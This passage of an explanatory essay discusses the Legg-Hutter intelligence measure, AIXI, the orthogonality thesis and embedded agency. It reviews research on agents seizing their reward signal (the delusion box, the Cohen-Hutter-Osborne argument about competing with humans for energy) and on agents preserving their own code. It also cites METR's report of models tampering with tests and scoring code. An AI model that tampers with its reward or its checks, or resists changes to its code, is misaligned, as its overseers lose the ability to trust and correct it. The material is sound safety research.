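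Alexander and Hutter also consider dropping the minus sign, so that an agent that minimises reward counts as highly intelligent. They compare this agent to someone who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test, which takes as much knowledge as getting every answer right. They say this version fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis more closely, but they regard both versions as valid. The signed score measures performance, and its absolute value measures how consistently an agent pushes its reward towards either extreme.

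A paperclip maximiser that ignores reward scores zero whether or not the sign of the score is dropped. So does an agent that tosses a coin at the start and then seeks or avoids reward with AIXI's skill, depending on the result. Also, on some symmetric machines, no program can work out from an agent's description whether its score is positive or negative. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

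A more thorough repair would score each agent by its own utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the measure doesn't do this because it would then favour agents whose utility functions have high values. An agent whose utility is 1 whatever happens would get a perfect score even if it did nothing. The measure therefore covers only agents whose utility is the reward they get from the environment.

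An evaluator could try to separate capability from goals by choosing the goals and testing a design that accepts any utility function. The score would be an average, over many functions, of how close the design came to the best possible result for each. A design that planned well for both paperclips and clean rivers would score highly, and the paperclip maximiser would be that design with one particular utility function. But the evaluator would have to choose weights for the goals as well as for the environments. The method also wouldn't work for a finished system whose goal nobody can replace.

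### AIXI with a different goal

The mathematics of AIXI already allows for other goals. Hibbard writes the value of a history *h* as

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_{a} v(ha), \qquad v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

Here *u* is the utility function, γ is the discount, *a* is an action and *o* is the observation that follows it. The function ρ gives the probability of each observation, so it contains the agent's beliefs about the world. In AIXI, *u*(*h*) is the latest reward. If *u*(*h*) is instead the number of new paperclips in view of the agent's camera, the agent plans for that with the same foresight, although it might find tampering with the camera easier than making paperclips.

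The theory behind the measure supports the orthogonality thesis most directly through AIXI. Stuart Armstrong's 2013 defence of a narrower version of the thesis relies partly on this agent. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical theoretical agents such as AIXI and as physically possible machines. He then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly.

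The step about AIXI is convincing, but nobody can build AIXI. The later steps matter more for real systems. One can change *u* in Hibbard's equations without changing ρ, but in a neural network the same training shapes both what the system knows and what it pursues, and there may be no separate part that contains the goal. Bostrom says that his thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice.

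Hutter has endorsed the thesis too. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which he co-wrote, states that intelligence is compatible with essentially any type of goal, and adds that beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. The thesis supports only the weaker conclusion that they *need* not emerge, and whether they do depends on how people build the system.

### General and instrumental intelligence

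In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Cannon object that the standard argument for a risk of human extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. (This Müller is not the one who studied reference machines.) The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is about general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. As examples of the instrumental sense, they cite Legg and Hutter's informal definition and a paper by Fox and Shulman that uses AIXI as its model.

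Müller and Cannon then try using the same sense of intelligence in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, they expect the machine to be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the machine might be like a chess program, which considers nothing beyond the board and so threatens nobody. To be dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But they see no reason why a machine that can do that wouldn't also ask whether winning is worth it.

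Müller and Cannon use the example of an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Risk arguments assume that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Hibbard's equations suggest a principled line. Realising that a bribe might work changes ρ, the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to, whereas deciding that winning doesn't matter would change *u*. AIXI considers every computable environment, including ones where bribery works, but nothing in its equations changes *u*. Müller and Cannon say that AIXI cannot revise its reward function, but they doubt that any notion of intelligence is both general enough to be dangerous and instrumental enough to exclude ethical reflection on goals. AIXI is a counterexample, at least in theory, because it can predict every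 ethical argument people might make without changing its goals in response, though this doesn't show that the machines people build will be like this.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reached a similar conclusion without using AIXI. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal. But it would judge any alternative, such as preserving ecosystems, only by the number of paperclips that would result. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its current one.

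Häggström also addresses the Go program's missing thoughts, arguing that intelligence includes rejecting false ideas, such as the idea that the moon consists of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone does not have negative utility as long as the number of wins stays the same. The program could fully understand the claim that killing everyone has negative utility and reject it as false.

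There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. It threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser complies, the AI will maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal because it expects this to result in more paperclips than refusing would.

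*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, concludes that cases like this refute only a strong version of the thesis, which holds that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in *any* environment. They don't refute a weaker version, which holds that each combination is possible in some environment. The example also depends on someone reading the agent's code, whereas in Legg and Hutter's framework the environment receives only the agent's actions.

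Häggström makes a larger concession, that his reply would mostly fail if there were an objectively true morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to follow. He admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable paperclip goal is possible, which is part of what is in dispute. He doubts that such a morality exists, but thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if it existed, it might not save humanity. If it required maximising pleasure, a machine might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

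Part of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could itself count as intelligence. By that definition, a paperclip maximiser might be rather stupid, but it would be no less dangerous. Bostrom had already warned that systems could fail demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

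### What goals to expect

The third claim, that capable systems are likely to have harmful goals, needs evidence about how their goals arise. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic for assuming an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that the two are inseparable in living things because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

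This is a good reason to expect abilities and values to be related in minds that evolved. It isn't a counterexample to Bostrom's thesis, which is about possible minds, and he had stressed that an artificial mind need not share the motives of evolved creatures. A close connection between intelligence and values also would not make a system safe, just as wolves are dangerous to sheep even though their intelligence and values evolved together.

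Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human-like values. That is plausible if engineers have to write the goal down, but less clear for systems that learn from large amounts of human behaviour, since these might pick up some human values or only learn to imitate them.

If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI that can revise its final goal could eventually settle on almost any goal, whereas if every intelligent agent discovers and follows the same morality, it could settle on only one. Häggström, drawing on comments from Armstrong, describes a middle position in which there are a moderate number of goals it might settle on, each reachable from a range of starting goals. Designers would then have less freedom to choose a system's goal than under the orthogonality thesis, and their main task would be to start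 it close enough to a good one.

### From a high score to power in this world

A harmful goal matters most in a system that can act on it effectively in our world. Legg and Hutter wrote that an agent with a high score would be an "impressively powerful and flexible piece of technology". Such an agent would do well in most simple environments, but the score is an average across environments, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the agent would be effective in ours.

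An agent can have almost the highest possible score and be useless in our world. Suppose it acts exactly like AIXI, except that it gives up permanently if the first hundred bits from its camera match the particular irregular string it would see in our world. There are $2^{100}$ strings of that length, and their probabilities in the mixture add up to at most 1, so their average probability is at most about $10^{-30}$. If this string is typical, the agent's score is lower than AIXI's by at most about that amount, because no environment gives a total reward of more than 1. Conversely, an agent that acts at random until it sees the string, and then acts brilliantly, scores hardly any more than a random agent, though it could be very powerful in our world.

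Nobody would build either agent on purpose, and real systems that learn well in many settings will probably learn well in this one too. But the formula doesn't guarantee this. Prior knowledge of our world also matters. Google's self-driving software would do worse than universal AI at tasks unrelated to driving, but Hibbard wouldn't want to ride in a car that universal AI was driving.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means. An agent can more easily achieve almost any long-term goal if it survives, keeps that goal and has plenty of resources. This thesis is compatible with the neutrality of the formula, in which every reward rule has an opposite.

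Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, and can then pull one lever. Levers A, B and C are behind the left door, and only D is behind the right. Consider eight goals: four that each reward pulling one particular lever, and their opposites, which each reward pulling any lever but that one. An agent that goes left can get the full reward under seven of the eight goals, while one that goes right can get it under only four. The set of goals treats all four levers alike, so the left door's advantage comes only from leaving more levers available. Reversing every goal leaves these numbers unchanged, because the set already contains each goal's opposite.

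The example treats all eight goals as equally likely, whereas the formula weights environments by program length. A reference machine with a very short program for "reward only D" could give higher scores to agents that go right. An agent that knows it wants D will go right whichever reference machine is used. Instrumental convergence is therefore a claim about most goals in some chosen range, and whether it applies to a real system depends on the system's goal and circumstances.

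An agent that generally wants to keep its goals might still change them for reasons other than the threat in Häggström's example. It might adopt the final goal of honouring its agreements, and let others verify this, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it. Bostrom also mentions that an agent might delete part of a complicated goal to save storage if that part is very unlikely ever to matter.

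A high Υ suggests that an agent would be good at gathering resources in environments that reward it for doing so. It doesn't show that the agent has a reason or the means to gather them in the real world. A real system can act only through the accounts, machines and people it can reach, and none of these affects its Υ. Two copies of the same program have the same Υ even if one runs on an isolated computer and the other controls a power grid.

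## Agents inside their environment and control over reward

The formula can leave out what a program is connected to because it treats every agent as separate from the world it acts on. The agent sends actions to the world and receives observations and rewards from it, and nothing else passes between them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

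A real machine is an embedded agent, meaning it is part of the world it acts on. Someone can switch it off, rewrite its program or damage its memory. Its computation takes time and electricity and gives off heat. Any reward it receives comes through a physical device, which the machine may be able to reach. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment can stop rewarding an agent, but it can't change the rule by which the agent chooses its actions.

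Legg and Hutter saw part of the problem. They kept rewards out of the agent's control because, they wrote, their framework "would become meaningless" otherwise. They suggested that taking drugs might be the human equivalent of an agent rewarding itself.

The definition rules out agents that set their own reward, but not agents that gain control of it through their actions. Suppose a camera watches a room, and the agent earns reward at each step when the picture shows a clean floor. The agent can clean the floor, or it can hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. If hanging the photograph is quicker, it earns more reward and adds more to the agent's Υ, because the formula has no term for the state of the floor.

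### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this kind of shortcut with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action with a small program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends and passes the result to the agent. At first, it passes everything on unchanged.

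An agent that wants reward can program the box to report the maximum, 1, at every step. It doesn't know for certain that there is a box, so it has to weigh the two possibilities. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1 - P)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

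$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

The threshold is about 67% if honest work yields a reward of 0.5 per step, and about 91% if it yields 0.9. A higher reward for honest work means the agent needs stronger evidence before it uses the box, but once it is sure the box exists, no reward below the maximum will stop it from using the box.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. One tries to reach a goal defined by its observations, and it uses the box to show itself success whenever that is quicker than reaching the goal. Another tries to predict its observations correctly, so it has the box produce something predictable. The last tries to learn as much as it can about the world. It gains little from a box that shows only what the agent tells it to show, and Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument covers only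 self-deception, and an agent that tries to learn as much as it can might still run experiments that people would object to.

Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agent's code. The box already gives the reward-seeking agent maximum reward, so only a change to its program could lower that reward. They consider a simplified case in which the only alternative program always sets the box to report zero. They argue that an optimal reward-seeker that knows its environment would then behave exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code.

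Ring and Orseau mostly offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also points out that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs. These arguments assume that the agent has explored enough to become confident that the box exists. AIXI may stop exploring before then, as the agent in the modified version of Stay did.

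### Goals about the world

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes the measure as LH(*A*) and treats it as the exact statement of the problem of collecting as much reward as possible from an environment that affects the agent only through its senses. He thinks that AIXI solves this problem, apart from some minor quibbles, but that it is the wrong problem, because people care about what happens in the world and not about what the agent observes.

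In one example, an agent earns reward only when its video feed shows smiling human faces. An agent with a high score on the Legg–Hutter measure would very likely put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. People could instead give out the reward themselves and penalise any attempt to seize it, but a capable enough agent might keep them happy while it looked for a way to take permanent control of the reward.

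Soares also mentions a real search process that found a shortcut. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002 that a genetic search they set up to design an oscillating circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

Soares uses the formula as a definition and doesn't estimate any system's score. But he overstates what a high score shows when he writes that such an agent is "extremely proficient at commandeering its reward channel". In the Alternate environment, the reward depends directly on the agent's actions, so there is no separate channel to seize. The same is probably true of many of the simple environments that receive most of the weight in the formula. A high score shows that an agent is good at collecting reward on average, but this might not include the skills needed to take over a reward device in our world.

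Hibbard had proposed a remedy in 2011. The agent would first infer a model of the world from its observations and then calculate its utility from the model. In the cleaning example, such an agent would gain nothing from the photograph, because its model would still contain a dirty floor.

It is difficult to identify what a goal refers to within the agent's model of the world. Soares illustrates this with a goal that seems easy to specify, making as much diamond as possible, where diamond is carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent's model could be any program that predicts its observations well, and no part of that program has to be labelled "carbon". If the model is based on quantum mechanics, it may contain only a rough counterpart to atoms. Soares calls this problem ontology identification and regards it as unsolved.

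### An argument about advanced agents

Ring and Orseau assumed an ideal agent. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that less-than-ideal agents would also take control of their reward if they were advanced enough. Their example is a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 indicating how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward.

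The agent's experience then fits two hypotheses: its reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera records. These numbers match unless something comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test the hypotheses by holding up paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If a reward of 1 follows, it has learned that it should keep a 1 there. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen said the key insight was that advanced agents would have to question what their rewards depend on.

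The danger comes from the agent's efforts to protect the camera. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article about the work in The Conversation, explains that the agent could always use more energy to further reduce the risk to the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

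The argument rests on six assumptions, in outline:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers have in mind.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough ways to act can probably manage it.
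6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible.

The first four are meant to show that the agent would interfere with its reward, and the last two are meant to show that people could not stop it.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the third and fourth. Suppose the agent weights hypotheses by simplicity, and the program for the hypothesis its designers intend is five bits shorter than the program for its rival. The odds in favour of the intended hypothesis are 32 to 1, and ordinary experience doesn't change them because both hypotheses fit it equally well. If the rival is true, controlling the camera would add 0.2 to the agent's future reward. If it is false, the test would reduce its reward by 0.001. The expected gain is about 0.006, which is larger than the expected loss, so the agent runs the test. With a difference of ten bits,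 the expected gain falls to about 0.0002, which is smaller than the expected loss, so the agent never runs it. Nobody knows how large the difference would be in a real system, or even which hypothesis would be simpler.

Other critics doubt that trained systems pursue reward at all. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward in training strengthens the computations that led to it, which is different from making the system want reward. Such a system might understand how its reward arises without wanting to control it. Similarly, a monk can predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation, but refuse it because it would change what he cares about.

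Cohen has replied that the argument applies to any agent that works out what counts as success from the rewards it observes and then pursues success, whatever its deeper motive. That seems right, and the paperclip maximiser that collects reward in the hope of earning paperclips is an example. But the reply leaves open whether training produces agents of this kind. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope noted that a system might also seize its reward button without wanting reward, to prevent further training from changing its values.

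The conclusion about human extinction applies to a narrower class of systems than the title suggests. Cohen later explained that by "sufficiently advanced" he means able to take over the world if it wanted to, and that he doesn't expect merely human-level AI to be an existential threat, except by helping to build something more advanced. The argument is mainly about what a sufficiently advanced system would do, not how soon anyone could build one.

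### What this implies for trained models

AIXI chooses every action by calculating expected reward, which a language model usually doesn't do. Developers may use rewards to adjust a language model's weights during training, but afterwards it can run without receiving any reward. They therefore can't use a result about AIXI to predict what a language model will do, unless training happens to produce a system that plans ahead to maximise reward.

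METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes tampered with tests or scoring code to get a high score without doing the task as intended. This confirms that shortcuts are a practical problem, but it doesn't show that the models were planning to maximise reward as AIXI does. Training may instead have reinforced tricks that had worked before.

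### Thinking that has physical effects

The separation between agent and environment hides more than reward. Soares describes a game in which an agent faces a box with ten prizes. The agent can safely take one prize, or do a very long computation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

Υ cannot represent this game, because the environment receives only the agent's actions. One agent might open the box after a long computation, and another because its designers had built in the answer. Both take the same action, so any environment in the formula must respond to them in the same way. In the game, however, only the first agent overheats. An evaluator could count heat as an extra action, but the agent would then have to include a particular computer as well as a rule for choosing actions.

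Embedded agents also have trouble representing themselves. Suppose a predictor considers only worlds whose programs take at most a million steps per turn. To make a prediction, it has to run many such programs, which takes more than a million steps. Any world that contains the predictor must therefore exceed the limit too, so, as Soares points out, the predictor gives zero probability to its own existence. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the predictor then needs more steps.

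### Space-time embedded intelligence

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already proposed a new measure for agents of this kind. They changed the framework in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory become part of the environment, which can rewrite both, but an outside computer of unlimited speed still runs the code. In the second, the environment runs the code too, so the agent can think only as fast as the world allows. The best agent is now

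$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step *t*, and ρ gives the probability of that content based on all earlier contents. The utility function *u* rates the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step *t*. The first program, $\pi_1$, can be at most $\tilde{l}$ bits long, a limit that Orseau and Ring interpret as the most that programmers are willing to write.

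The formula has no separate actions, observations or rewards. The programmers choose the agent's first program, which is the only choice left. After that, the world determines what happens to the agent.

Orseau and Ring describe an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives, and moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. Suppose the first 100 steps count equally and a glider will hit the heart just after step 5. A program that dodges at once and survives all 100 steps has a value of 1. A program that spends ten steps working out a better dodge is hit before it moves and has a value of 0.05. Under Υ, the environment waits for the agent to act, so the slower program would have had time to dodge.

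Embedding can also change which behaviour is best. Under Υ, an agent never gains by acting randomly. But Orseau and Ring (2012) show in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that in some environments that can alter an agent's memory, only random behaviour is optimal.

The new measure can also rate the state of the world directly, because Orseau and Ring allow $\pi_t$ to cover the whole environment after the first step. Seizing a reward signal would then achieve nothing in itself. But someone has to write a utility function that picks out the right features of the world, the same difficulty Soares describes using the example of diamonds.

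The new formula also has drawbacks. Choosing a reference machine fixes the weights in Υ, whereas the new formula needs a ρ that describes the world the agent will live in, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it. Soares objects that if people must supply their beliefs about the world in advance, the definition explains little about how an agent should learn about it. The boundary of the agent can also blur or disappear soon after the first step, so it may become unclear what the measure is rating. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

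### Computational dualism

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, which compares the reference machine to an interpreter, Michael Timothy Bennett argues more broadly that theories such as AIXI repeat Descartes's division between mind and body, with software as the mind and hardware as the body. What a program does depends on the machine that runs it, so he considers it a mistake to call software intelligent in itself. He proposes a model in which agent and environment are both made of states of a single world, and uses it to derive upper limits on intelligence. He concludes that general AI will be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed.

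Bennett is right that program text has no behaviour until something runs it. But Υ scores behaviour, not the text, so a robot's hardware and software together can have a definite score on a given reference machine. His objection is much more serious when the world can change the hardware, because the robot may then stop following the policy that was scored. His conclusion about safety is weaker, because physical limits apply to people too, and a machine could be well below any theoretical maximum and still be far more capable than people are.

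An agent can be embedded in its environment without having a robot's body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* argues that intelligence can exist without a body. A program on a server still depends on electricity, memory chips and whoever has access to them.

### Versions of AIXI that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter look for a smaller change that keeps most of the original theory. AIXI predicts its observations but treats its own actions as free choices. Their "joint AIXI" applies a universal prior to the whole history of actions and observations, so the same hypotheses predict both.

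Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but no one had analysed it in detail. The worry is that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so it may have no hypothesis that correctly describes its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter examine the worst case, in which the actions are the sequence that would mislead the agent most. They use a simple environment that copies each action, 0 or 1, back to the agent. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next copy will match the action.

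The universal prior reserves some probability for histories that stop, so its predicted probabilities can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to exactly 1 makes joint AIXI eventually predict correctly in every deterministic environment where the interaction continues forever, even with the most misleading actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether anything similar holds in environments that involve chance. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the misleading actions itself, so the failure may never occur in practice.

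They are more enthusiastic about reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI developed in 2015. It adds an imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. This lets an agent form hypotheses about itself. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate the agent ever more closely.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies self-prediction to groups of agents. An agent uncertain about its own future actions can treat those actions as evidence about other agents that run similar algorithms. The paper finds that this allows forms of cooperation unavailable to agents that consider themselves separate from the world.

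Reflective AIXI can reason about a world that contains agents like itself, but it still has unlimited computing power, so it would never overheat in Soares's game or have its heart destroyed by a glider while it was thinking. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation and say it is unclear how such an agent would respond to a chance to improve itself.
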